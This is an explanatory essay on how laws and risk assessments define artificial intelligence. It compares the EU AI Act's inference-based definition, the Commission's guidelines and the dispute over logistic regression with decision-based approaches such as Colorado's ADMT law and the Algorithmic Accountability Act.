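# Defining artificial intelligence for law and risk assessment when ordinary algorithms cause the same harms

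## What a definition of AI does in a law and in a risk assessment

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer programs that do work people associate with intelligence, such as recognising faces, producing text or estimating who will repay a loan. Researchers have used the term since 1955 without agreeing on what it covers. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, surveyed definitions by computer scientists, legal scholars and governments and found none that was generally accepted. This causes few problems in everyday talk, but it matters when a legislature attaches duties to "AI" or an agency assesses the risks of "AI", because someone must then decide which programs count. That decision is hard partly because many of the harms people blame on AI also come from programs that almost nobody would call AI.

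### One decision, three programs

Suppose a benefits office wants to stop payments to people who under-report their income. In the simplest version, a clerk types a spreadsheet formula that compares the monthly income a claimant declared with the income the employer reported, and shows "stop" if the gap exceeds €500.

A second office uses logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The office takes several thousand old cases, each of which a caseworker marked as overpaid or correctly paid, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that make those outcomes most probable. The result is an equation:

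p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂))

Here p is the estimated probability of overpayment, x₁ is the income gap in hundreds of euros, x₂ is the number of times the claimant moved house in the past year, and the b's are the weights. If the fitted weights are −3, 0.5 and 0.8, a claimant with a €600 gap and two moves scores −3 + 3 + 1.6 = 1.6, which makes p about 0.83. The office stops payment when p is above 0.8, so it stops paying this claimant.

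A third office uses a large language model, a program with billions of numerical weights that developers train to predict the next piece of text. A caseworker pastes in the claimant's file and asks whether payments should continue. The model outputs "stop" and a paragraph of reasons.

Suppose the employer mistakenly reported two months' pay as one month's. All three offices cut off the same person, who loses the same rent money because of that error and may never learn which program was involved.

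Each office ran an algorithm, meaning a finite set of steps that turns inputs into an output, whether a person wrote the steps or a computer learned them from data. Only the second and third used machine learning, in which data, rather than a programmer, determines part of the rule. The data determined three numbers in the regression and billions in the language model. The first two offices' programs are more alike than they look, because once the weights are in place, the regression is a formula that the clerk could paste into the same spreadsheet. They differ in where the numbers came from, which nobody can see by watching the program run.

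A model is the product of training, such as the equation with its weights or the language model. A system is the model plus everything around it, in this case the income data, the 0.8 cut-off and the letter sent to the claimant. Margaret Mitchell, a machine learning researcher, makes the same distinction in *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook that Cavello, Garcia and Tursman edited for the policy programme Aspen Digital. She describes ChatGPT as a product that combines a model with hand-written rules and other ordinary programming. A law about models mainly affects whoever trained them, while a law about systems can also bind the office.

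The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a law of the second kind for most purposes, and its definition depends on whether a system "infers" how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, exclude standard spreadsheet software and include language models. Whether the definition covers the regression is disputed. The guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, and name logistic regression in that passage. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) replied in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that this exclusion covers only optimisation, so a regression used to judge who qualifies for public assistance is still AI. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, but ICCL is probably right, because the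 Commission's own examples of AI include fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions, which are close to what the second office built.

Judging eligibility for essential public benefits is one of the Act's high-risk uses, and the rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. From that date, the office with the language model will be subject to those rules, while the office with the spreadsheet will have no obligations under the Act.

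Colorado chose a different definition in 2026, when it replaced its two-year-old AI law with one about "automated decision-making technology". The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes this as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. All three programs fit that description. But the law exempts spreadsheets that require manual human analysis and do not use machine learning, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*. The law could therefore treat identical spreadsheets in two offices differently. The clerk's formula is exempt if a person has to study the result before acting on it, but probably not if the cell alone stops the payment.

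### What depends on the definition

The scope of a law is the set of systems, people and uses it applies to. Schuett divides it into what the law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. A definition of AI formally settles only the first of these, but the others depend on it. The EU Act places its duties on "providers" and "deployers" of AI systems, roughly those who supply them and those who use them in their work. If the benefits office's program is not an AI system, the office is not a deployer of one, and the Act does not regulate its use of the program.

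The European Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the EU AI Act, because the duties attach to particular practices and uses. The definition determines which systems the Act can cover, and lists of uses then determine which of those systems have duties. A definition that is too narrow is therefore harder to correct than one that is too broad, because a well-drawn list can spare harmless systems but cannot bring back a system that the definition excludes.

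In a risk assessment, the definition determines what analysts examine. They may be building a threat model, a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, to whom, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Nobody is fined for misreading their definition, and they can change it partway through if it works badly. A loose definition can even help. O'Shaughnessy (2022) observed in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* that vague definitions helped AI researchers by attracting money for a wide set of problems and holding the field together while its favoured methods changed.

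Disagreement over a definition can hold up work even when no penalties depend on it. In 2017 New York's city council created a task force to address the city's growing use of automated decision systems. The task force had no power to impose fines, but as O'Shaughnessy tells it, its members still could not agree on what an "automated decision system" was, and one city agency objected that the proposed wording might include formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its aim from examining how the city used these systems to defining which ones deserved oversight.

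A law and a risk assessment can need different definitions of AI because different people use them. People with a legal duty have to be able to recognise it in advance, while an analyst has to examine a harm whatever causes it. Someone studying how claimants wrongly lose their benefits should look at all three offices, since they would learn little from the one with the language model alone. Someone asking what language models add to the problem wants a narrow category, but still needs the other two offices for comparison.

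A definition of AI written for one purpose tends to cause problems when it is used for another. In its 2018 defense act, the US Congress defined AI very broadly, which helped the Department of Defense coordinate its programmes and track its spending on AI. Mark Dalton, who covers that act in Cavello and colleagues' handbook, thinks the breadth suited those tasks but has caused problems where regulators, who need more precision, borrowed the wording. Narrow definitions have the same problem. In the same handbook, Ranjit Singh recommends the definition of "dual-use foundation model" from a revoked 2023 presidential order for laws on weapons and cyberattacks, but advises against it for laws on workplace discrimination or surveillance.

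Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, take the point further on behalf of two American advocacy groups. They list benefits eligibility systems, chatbots and fingerprint readers among the things people call AI, and note that nobody applies the same rules to children's bicycles and commercial airliners because both are vehicles. This is a fair objection to imposing one set of duties on everything called AI, but a weaker one to a broad definition that sets different duties for different systems within it.

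### Six requirements for a legal definition

Schuett drew on higher law to derive four requirements that any legal definition must meet. His sources were the EU principles of proportionality and legal certainty, the American doctrine against vague statutes, and the need for a regulation to achieve its aim. He added two more requirements as good legislative practice.

A definition must be neither over-inclusive, covering cases that do not need the rule, nor under-inclusive, missing cases that do. The computer scientist John McCarthy described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in the world, and a definition of AI built on that phrase makes both errors. It covers game-playing programs, which do not need the rule. It also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals, even though regulators should worry about such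 a car. Because a badly chosen criterion produces both errors at once, drafters cannot fix it just by making the definition broader or narrower.

The third requirement is precision. Some definitions describe AI as a system that acts rationally. Schuett asks how often a system must choose the best action to qualify, since even a very good one sometimes fails to. The fourth requirement is that people without expert knowledge should, at least in principle, be able to understand and apply the definition. Schuett considered it debatable whether existing definitions meet this requirement. Mitchell is more critical of the word "infers" in the current definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Engineers understand it as a technical operation, but ordinary readers take it to mean reasoning and may conclude that the machine thinks.

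A definition should also be practicable, meaning that officials can apply it with little effort, using information they usually have. The Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its written conversation from a person's, falls far short of this requirement because no court could run one every time a party disputed whether a program was AI.

The last requirement is flexibility as technology changes. Schuett thought existing definitions did well on this, since some were decades old and still usable. O'Shaughnessy gives a likely counterexample. The OECD's 2019 wording mentioned only "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which arguably left out programs that generate pictures and text, though a lawyer could reply that a language model produces text as a string of predictions. The OECD added "content" in 2023.

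Some of these requirements conflict. A list of technical capabilities is precise but goes out of date, while a comparison with human intelligence lasts for decades but is vague. Schuett doubts that any definition of AI could meet all six requirements, though he admits that his grading is subjective, and he would have lawmakers base their rules on other terms. Courts manage with many vague words, but he argues that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is among the vaguest terms.

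### Four families of definition

Legislators usually adapt an existing definition of AI. Cavello and colleagues trace almost every legal definition, in force or proposed, to one of four earlier definitions.

The oldest family of definitions began with the American defense act of 2018, which offers five overlapping descriptions of AI, including systems that learn from experience and techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". The second began with the OECD's 2019 definition, which in its revised form describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The EU Act uses nearly the same words. The third began with the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that members of Congress have introduced repeatedly since 2019 but never passed. It covers automated decision systems, which the 2022 version defines as any computation "the result of which serves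 as a basis for a decision or judgment", whatever the technique. The newest began with the EU Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

Going by the wording alone, and leaving aside which organisations each law binds, the three benefits programs would fare roughly as follows.

| Family | Spreadsheet formula | Logistic regression | Large language model |
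|---|---|---|---|
| US defense act | Arguable | Probably covered | Covered |
| OECD, as the EU applies it | Not covered | In dispute | Covered |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General-purpose AI | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, with duties mainly on the model's developer |

The "arguable" in the first row comes from Dalton, who warns that approximating a cognitive task could describe a rule-based program. Nobody seriously disputes the last column. People disagree about the other two, and about whether the language model should face rules that don't apply to the systems in those columns. The table does not map neatly onto the four main positions in this dispute, because drafters often combine wording from several families.

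Some people think lawmakers can define AI by how a system works, chiefly by whether it derives its own way of producing outputs or follows steps that people wrote. Others would define the decision instead, such as stopping someone's benefits, and have the law cover any computation that contributes to it. A third group would leave AI undefined and write the law against the harm itself, arguing that wrongly stopping someone's benefits is wrong whatever caused it. A fourth group thinks only the most capable models pose dangers new enough to need their own definition.

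## The view that AI can be defined by how a system works

The case for defining AI by how a system works starts from a difference between two of the benefits offices. Someone at the office with the spreadsheet chose €500 as the gap that stops payments, and a claimant can ask that person why. At the office with the regression, two house moves add 1.6 to a claimant's score, slightly more than a €300 gap in declared income does. Nobody there chose that weight; the fitting procedure derived it from old cases. People who move often may really receive more overpayments, or caseworkers may have checked their files more closely in the past and so caught more errors, but the equation would look the same in either case.

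People who build such a program therefore learn what it does partly by trying it out. The European Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, gives a similar reason for the law, which is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision and so may struggle to show that it unfairly denied them a job or a benefit. The Act's duties for high-risk systems fit this reason, since they include testing before launch, logs of what the system does and a way for people to oversee it. A one-line rule needs such measures less because an inspector can read it.

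A general definition could also save a lot of legal work. A company that sells scoring software to banks, employers and benefits offices would have to decide only once whether its product is an AI system. If governments abroad used the same definition, the company would not have to decide again for each country. These savings depend on governments sharing a definition and on the definition being clear enough to apply.

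### From the OECD's wording to Article 3(1)

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, point out that this definition covers a thermostat. A thermostat is a machine, a person sets its objective, and it decides when to heat the room. The governor on a steam engine, which mechanically regulates the engine's speed, would qualify too.

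The OECD rewrote the definition in 2023. It added "content" to the outputs, replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones, and noted that systems differ in how far they adapt after deployment. Most importantly, a system now has to infer from its input how to generate outputs, whereas before it only had to "make" them. Bezerra and colleagues think that simple devices still fit the definition, and one could loosely describe a thermostat as inferring from the temperature whether to switch on the heating.

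The EU followed a similar route. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act combined the OECD's 2019 wording with a list of techniques that included methods from statistics and mathematical optimisation, so it would almost certainly have covered the second office's regression. The final Act dropped the list, and its Article 3(1) uses the OECD's revised wording with small changes. A looser description of techniques remains in recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own.

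The OECD's wording is widely used. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Paul Weitzel found the 2019 version in policies from Australia, Chile, Peru and the White House. He found the revised objectives clause in the EU Act, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and a vetoed Californian bill. To see how far governments agree, he gathered one hundred laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, using news reports, policy trackers, law firms' bulletins and his own searches. He coded every word of each definition by hand and grouped words with similar meanings, such as "learning" and "adapting".

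| Element | Documents, out of 100 | Share of the 68 that define AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 | 79% |
| Runs on a machine or other specified substrate | 48 | 71% |
| Is a "system" | 48 | 71% |
| Learns or adapts | 46 | 68% |
| Generates outputs | 42 | 62% |
| Resembles human intelligence or abilities | 36 | 53% |
| Pursues objectives | 33 | 49% |
| Infers or reasons | 31 | 46% |
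| Names particular techniques | 17 | 25% |

The other 32 documents do not define AI. They include the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and some binding rules in China.

These numbers weaken the argument from shared wording. Fewer than half of the documents that define AI mention inference, the element that is supposed to separate AI from ordinary software, and slightly more rely on a resemblance to human beings. Weitzel does not present the survey as comprehensive, and it gives a non-binding strategy the same weight as the EU Act. He meant to include only adopted policies, but his appendix contains bills such as Canada's C-27. He did find that the EU's definition is the most common one. It is fair to call the OECD's wording the leading one, but governments are far from a consensus.

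### The one element that excludes much

The Commission's guidelines divide Article 3(1)'s definition of an AI system into seven elements, six of which exclude very little. An AI system is machine-based, has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, has objectives, infers how to generate outputs, produces certain kinds of outputs, and can influence its surroundings through them.

"Machine-based" covers all kinds of hardware and software. The European Commission includes quantum computers, and even biological systems if they compute. The term covers both the spreadsheet and the language model, but not a caseworker working with pencil and paper.

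The autonomy requirement is less demanding than it sounds. Recital 12 requires "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission takes this to exclude only systems that work entirely under manual control. A program can count as autonomous even if a person types in every input, provided that the program generates the output itself, as the clerk's formula does. Weitzel gives the example of displaying a photograph of a dog across a laptop screen, where the computer sets over two million pixels and the user specifies none of them. He would prefer laws to require "substantial" autonomy or, better still, to name the decision they are meant to regulate, such as firing someone.

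Adaptiveness means a system keeps learning while in use. Under the Act, an AI system "may" do this but doesn't have to, so a regression whose weights never change after launch can still count as AI.

Weitzel argues that the OECD's original reference to "human-defined" objectives would have excluded a system that had begun to pursue goals of its own, which is the kind of system regulators should worry about most. He thinks that "explicit or implicit" repeats the mistake, because he reads an implicit objective as one that follows from an explicit one. The Commission reads the phrase more broadly, so that an implicit objective can also come from the training data or be deduced from the system's behaviour. This reading would cover a program that pursues a goal nobody gave it, but it also means that almost any working program has an objective in the legal sense.

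The definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but the words "such as" leave the list open. Weitzel notes that the categories overlap, since a streaming service that recommends a film is also predicting that the viewer will like it. The type of output is also a poor guide to danger. A program that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend can do far more damage than one that recommends films, even if it makes no recommendation to the parole board. Weitzel thinks any working machine would meet the requirement that its outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

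That leaves inference, which the Commission calls indispensable. Engineers often use the word to mean running the model, but the Commission also includes the phase when developers build the system. It relies on recital 12, which refers to a capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data" and excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". The €500 rule fails this test, but the regression passes because its weights came from data, even though it only does arithmetic when the office uses it.

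Recital 12 describes two kinds of techniques that allow a system to infer. One is machine learning, and the other is "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded. The Commission's example of the second kind is early medical diagnosis software, which developers built by interviewing doctors and turning their knowledge into rules.

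This example is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of human-written rules, since people wrote every rule in those programs. The best explanation is probably that such a program chains its rules together and can reach conclusions that no expert listed in advance, whereas the person who writes a single fixed rule knows exactly what it will do. But that is a difference of degree, and some programs are hard to place. For example, a benefits agency might encode several thousand provisions of social security law and have a program work out which apply to a claimant, and it is unclear whether that program would be AI. The guidelines don't help much, because a later passage mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what makes them different.

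### The Commission's four exclusions

The Commission knew that a broad reading of inference would cover a lot of ordinary software, so its guidelines describe four groups of systems that fall outside the definition. The Commission admits that some of these systems can infer "in a narrow manner".

One group consists of systems that improve mathematical optimisation, the search for the best values in a well-defined calculation. For example, a weather model uses machine learning to approximate how clouds behave, because calculating this from the laws of physics would take too long, and a satellite operator uses machine learning to predict network traffic and share out bandwidth. Both systems learn from data, but the learned part only makes an established calculation faster or more efficient.

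Basic data processing is the least controversial group. It covers databases that sort and filter records, standard spreadsheets without AI functions, software that calculates an average from a survey, and programs that only describe or display data. A dashboard showing sales by region, for example, is outside the definition, and the Commission points out that it doesn't recommend which products to promote.

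Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves, assumes the opponent will make the best reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula that needs no learning from data. Researchers have treated such programs as AI since the 1950s. The guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that count as AI, so a developer who uses search could cite the guidelines to argue either that the system is AI or that it isn't.

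The last group, simple prediction systems, includes a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average and one that estimates how long a customer will wait for support. The exclusion covers any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system uses machine learning. Read literally, this makes a program's legal status depend on how well a simpler program would do the same job. If a bank's neural network predicted defaults no better than a simple average, it would not count as AI, and applicants would lose the Act's protection because the bank's model was bad. Schuett found a similar fault in definitions that require a system to achieve its goals. A court could avoid this result by limiting the exclusion to averages and similar baselines, the only cases the Commission gives as examples.

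### The dispute over logistic regression

The dispute over regression is about how to read the guidelines' sentence on optimisation, which excludes systems that "accelerate and approximate" traditional methods "such as linear or logistic regression". A narrow reading excludes only the tools that speed up such methods, while a wide reading also excludes the regression models themselves.

The Commission's next sentence supports the wide reading. In it, the Commission says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that long-established use of a system may be a sign of this. The examples, however, support the narrow reading, since they concern clouds and satellites and none involves a decision about a person.

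ICCL defends the narrow reading by citing a later paragraph, which contrasts adjustments that improve a system's computational performance with "adjustments of their decision making models". When a regression is used to decide who should receive public assistance, it is the decision-making model. ICCL also finds a contradiction between the guidelines and the Act. According to recital 12, a system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL takes any one of the three to be enough. If so, the Commission can't say that a model infers but does only basic data processing. ICCL calls the reference to long use "bizarre" because a method's age has nothing to do with how it works.

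The Act's list of high-risk uses also supports ICCL's view. The list includes credit scoring, and lenders have used logistic regression for credit scores for decades. If regression were not AI, the rule on credit scoring would not cover many of the scores that lenders use, and a bank could avoid the Act by choosing an older method.

The Commission could reasonably reply that people have studied regression for a very long time, that a regression may have only a few weights, and that an inspector can see what each one does. Opacity is one of the Commission's main reasons for having the Act, and a regression with three weights is hardly opaque. This is a good argument for giving simple models lighter duties, but it doesn't show that they don't infer. An inspector can also read a weight without knowing whether it is justified, as with the 0.8 for each house move.

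### Five programs under the definition

A decision-tree ensemble is another common way to score people. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than €2,000 a month. A training procedure uses past cases to choose the questions and their order. An ensemble combines the answers of many trees, often hundreds. The definition and the guidelines together give roughly these results.

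| Program | Source of the rule | Most relevant exclusion | AI system under the EU Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed eligibility rule | A person wrote it | Basic data processing | No |
| Spreadsheet with a clerk's formula | A person typed it | Basic data processing | No |
| Logistic regression credit score | Data set the weights | Optimisation, on the wide reading | Probably |
| Decision-tree ensemble | Data set the questions and cut-offs | None that clearly applies | Yes |
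| Large language model | Data set billions of weights | None | Yes |

Whether a spreadsheet counts as AI can depend on where its formulas come from. If a clerk pastes the fitted regression into a cell, the software is still an ordinary spreadsheet, but the numbers in the formula come from data. A court would have to decide whether the "system" is the spreadsheet or the model inside it. If ICCL is right about regression, the classification should probably depend on the model, since otherwise anyone could avoid the Act by copying an equation into a different program.

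A procedure trained on old cases might produce a small decision tree that stops payments if the income gap exceeds €500 and the claimant has moved more than once. An experienced caseworker might write exactly the same rule. The two programs would have identical code and treat every claimant identically, but only the learned one could be an AI system. "How a system works" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the Act's test, which is mostly about how people made the system. Supporters of the definition can accept this, because they have always argued that somebody can explain a written rule and perhaps nobody can explain a learned one. However, a claimant who loses benefits may care less about whether anyone can explain the rule than about the lost money.

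### Whether inference marks a real difference

Weitzel thinks the definition can't rely on inference to distinguish AI from other tools. His first example is a chart that converts cups to litres. The chart takes an input, applies a very small model (0.24 litres to the cup) and produces information the user did not have. If that is inference, then a mercury thermometer infers the temperature and a sundial infers the time. By his count, a quarter of the jurisdictions in his survey use definitions that would cover a sundial.

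Recital 12 seems to rule such things out by requiring more than basic data processing. Weitzel replies with a result by Alan Turing, who described an imaginary machine that follows rules to read and change symbols on a paper tape, one at a time. Turing proved that a machine this simple can carry out any computation, given the right tape and rules. A language model is therefore also basic data processing, repeated an enormous number of times. The same is true of every program, so "basic data processing" can't separate some programs from others. Weitzel concludes that the EU's definition covers almost any modern application, including Microsoft Word and Minecraft.

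The argument succeeds against the words "basic data processing" and weakens the exclusions that depend on them, but it does less damage to the definition as a whole. Turing's result concerns what a machine does when it runs, while the definition in recital 12 also depends on who defined the rules. People wrote the number in the conversion chart and marked the scale on the thermometer, and programmers wrote the rules for most of what happens in Minecraft. Turing's machine could run a language model, but its tape would have to contain billions of numbers that no person chose. In Word, the spreadsheet-like features follow written rules, but the suggestions for finishing a sentence come from a statistical model of language, and it seems reasonable to call that part AI.

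Weitzel's own advice is closer to the EU's approach than his criticism suggests. He would drop inference as the test and ask whether a system uses machine learning, at least where lawmakers want to regulate the most powerful models. That would exclude programs that only apply experts' rules. He accepts this because those programs have not shown the same abilities. It would also settle whether the agency's thousands of encoded provisions count as AI. He still doubts that any single definition can work for every law, and suggests that lawmakers decide in each field which kind of error they would rather make.

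Bezerra and colleagues approach the problem as computer scientists. Their VADER framework scores a definition of AI against six requirements:

- It favours no technology or part of the market.
- Its technical terms are unambiguous.
- It avoids subjective terms such as "cognitive abilities".
- It excludes work from outside computing, such as mechanical engineering.
- It excludes computing that is not AI, such as ordinary databases.
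- It includes all AI techniques.

They check the last three against a collection of examples. A definition that favours some technology, or that covers engineering or ordinary computing, receives the worst score, "critical risk". One that is ambiguous, subjective or incomplete receives "revision needed". Only a definition that meets all six requirements is appropriate for regulation, and none of the six definitions they assessed met them all. Both versions of the OECD's text scored "critical risk", as did the American Algorithmic Accountability Act and bills from Britain and Brazil. The EU Act scored best, with "revision needed". Because of Recital 12, it does not cover thermostats, but they thought its two families of techniques left out some kinds of AI.

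The result supports the EU's decision to explain inference in a recital, but it deserves less weight as a general ranking. The examples assume an answer to what counts as AI, since the authors took their AI techniques from a standard textbook and a university curriculum. The American bill scored badly for covering ordinary software, although it defines automated decision systems and was meant to cover such software. The criticism of the EU Act may also be too harsh, because under recital 12 the techniques only "include" the two families. The authors propose listing techniques that only AI systems use, but somebody would have to update that list as researchers invented new ones.

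### The risk tiers and the timetable

Defenders of the EU definition can reply to the Minecraft and sundial examples that the Act's risk tiers, rather than its definition, determine which rules apply to a system. The Act bans some practices, sets detailed rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and sets transparency rules for certain systems, such as chatbots and image generators. Almost none of these rules apply to a game that fits Article 3(1) but falls into none of these categories.

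Weitzel accepts much of the reply but sees a problem with the word "system", which no policy in his survey defines. He imagines a hiring app that uses a weather service to estimate how many outdoor workers an employer will want. Hiring is a high-risk use, so if the weather service is part of the same system, the duties might also apply to a company that has never heard of the app. This could happen often, because modern programs depend on so much code and data from outside sources. The risk tiers don't prevent it, because the hiring app is high-risk and the dispute is about what counts as part of it.

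The reply also does nothing for people who think the definition is too narrow, since no tier can reach the benefits office's fixed rule.

The EU has also postponed many of the duties. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL sets out the resulting timetable as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
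|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition, eight prohibitions and rules on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Separate rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and the Act's general provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material, and the end of a grace period for labelling |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits |
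| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities |

The labelling duty requires providers to mark the output of generative AI in a machine-readable form. The grace period covered systems on the market before August 2026. Luiza Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the labelling duty, and at €35 million or 7% for breaching the new ban, whichever is higher.

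As of December 2026, the prohibitions and transparency duties apply, but the high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. Once they do, a benefits office using an old regression model may still be exempt for a time, even if ICCL is right, because the guidelines refer to a clause that protects systems already in service.

The dispute over regression already affects the Act's prohibitions, one of which bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime, with an exception for systems that support a human assessment of objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Suppose a police force uses a logistic regression to score residents from their personal profiles alone. On ICCL's reading of the guidelines, the force may have been breaking the law since February 2025. If the exclusion is read widely, the Act doesn't apply to the score, just as it doesn't apply to a checklist written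 by officers.

The Commission has not settled which reading is correct. In February 2025, in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, it promised to update the guidelines in light of practical experience and new questions. When it issued the formal text that July, the passages that ICCL had criticised were still there. In October 2026 its overview page still linked to the February guidelines, and there is no sign of a revision since. The police force would have to choose one reading and risk a court choosing the other.

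## The view that law should define the decision and not the technology

A person denied a loan is in the same position whether a neural network or a spreadsheet produced the refusal. Supporters of a decision-based definition therefore think the law should identify the decisions that matter, such as those about loans, jobs, housing and public benefits, and cover any computation that makes them or serves as a basis for them. Such a law regulates automated decision systems and need not mention AI.

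In *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (2022), the legal scholar Rashida Richardson describes how a formula in an Excel spreadsheet cut Medicaid health care benefits by 20% or 30% for 3,600 people in Idaho with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The cuts worsened some people's health, and a court found them unconstitutional. Under the EU's definition of AI, lawyers would first have to establish whether people or data had set the numbers in the formula, though the answer has no bearing on how much care anyone lost. *What's in a Name?*, a survey of definitions by the American privacy group EPIC, points out that a simpler system is not necessarily less harmful or more accurate.

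Defining the law's scope by the decision also makes it easier for people to tell whether the law protects them. A claimant knows that the benefits office stopped the payments, but usually can't find out whether a caseworker wrote the rule or an algorithm learned it from old cases. Two offices that run identical decision trees would have the same duties, whereas under the EU Act their duties differ if only one of the trees was learned from data. The wording should also last longer, because it would still cover loan refusals when banks adopt new methods.

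If only the decision matters, though, it is hard to see why the law should apply only when a computer is used, since a caseworker with a pencil can make the same mistake. One reply is that a faulty formula repeats its error in every file, as in Idaho, while a caseworker's slip affects only one. Another is that people defer to computers. Richardson cites research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, which is more likely when staff are inexperienced or overworked. These are good reasons to single out computation, but accepting them means accepting that the technology matters to some extent. That narrows the disagreement with the EU's approach to whether the law should single out computation or inference.

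### Richardson's two definitions and the bills in Congress

Richardson developed her definitions in workshops with researchers from several disciplines. She wrote two because she thinks legislators have two aims. She limited both to government decisions, though she says they could also apply to private companies.

Her comprehensive definition is for investigative laws, such as those that set up a task force or order agencies to list their systems. It covers any tool, method or formula that uses computation to "automate, analyze, aid, augment, and/or replace" government decisions, judgments or policy implementation. It then lists 25 things such a tool might do, from predicting and scoring to merely listing or calculating. The narrow definition is for laws that ban systems or impose demanding duties such as audits. It covers systems that "aid or replace" government decisions affecting people's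 opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety, and it gives only five examples of what they do.

Both definitions describe functions in ordinary words. Richardson criticises laws that list techniques such as linear regression, because they assume that judges, officials and the public know what the techniques are. Most people can see the problem when a program lists people it should rank, but few would notice the wrong kind of regression.

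Even the narrow definition covers a lot, so Richardson expects legislators to write exemptions. She would exempt email spam filters, since agencies don't use them to make decisions about the public, even if a bad filter occasionally blocks an important message. She would not exempt accounting software as a class. Some packages only record payments, while others help an agency decide whom to lay off or which services to cut, so officials would have to look at how each agency uses its software. This is sensible policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a definition be practicable. An agency can't tell from a product's name whether the law applies, and it may have to check again whenever its staff find a new use for the product.

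The bills in Congress take a similar approach to private companies. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 defined an automated decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" affecting consumers, and attached its main duties to "high-risk" systems. The 2022 version replaced "facilitates" with the wording about serving as a basis for a decision, and added the term "augmented critical decision process". *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* (2022), from Senator Baldwin's office, explains that this term covers any procedure that uses an automated decision system to make a critical decision, such as one about housing or employment.

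The second term requires a company to assess the whole procedure, including the staff who act on a score. According to Tech Brew's *The Algorithmic Accountability Act is back* (2022), the company would also have to describe the manual process that the system replaces and explain why it needs to replace it. A company could not easily do this by examining its software alone. The terms remain in US Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), the latest version of the bill.

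### How such a law narrows itself

A law that covered every computation behind every decision would apply to a restaurant's till. Drafters avoid this in four main ways, none of which requires a definition of AI.

These laws can limit the kinds of decisions they cover. Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers "consequential" decisions in seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It leaves out low-stakes matters such as routine scheduling. Australia's law has no closed list and covers any decision likely to significantly affect a person's rights or interests, whether the effect is good or bad.

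Laws that define the decision can also require the computer's output to carry a certain weight in it. The *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, gives two spreadsheet examples. An Excel formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and so largely determines whom staff speak to first, is covered. A formula that only works out a person's age from a date of birth is not, because its contribution is not substantial. Whether the age formula's contribution is substantial depends on the decision, however. If a pension is available to everyone over 67 and nobody else, the formula practically determines who gets it, and an error could stop someone's pension.

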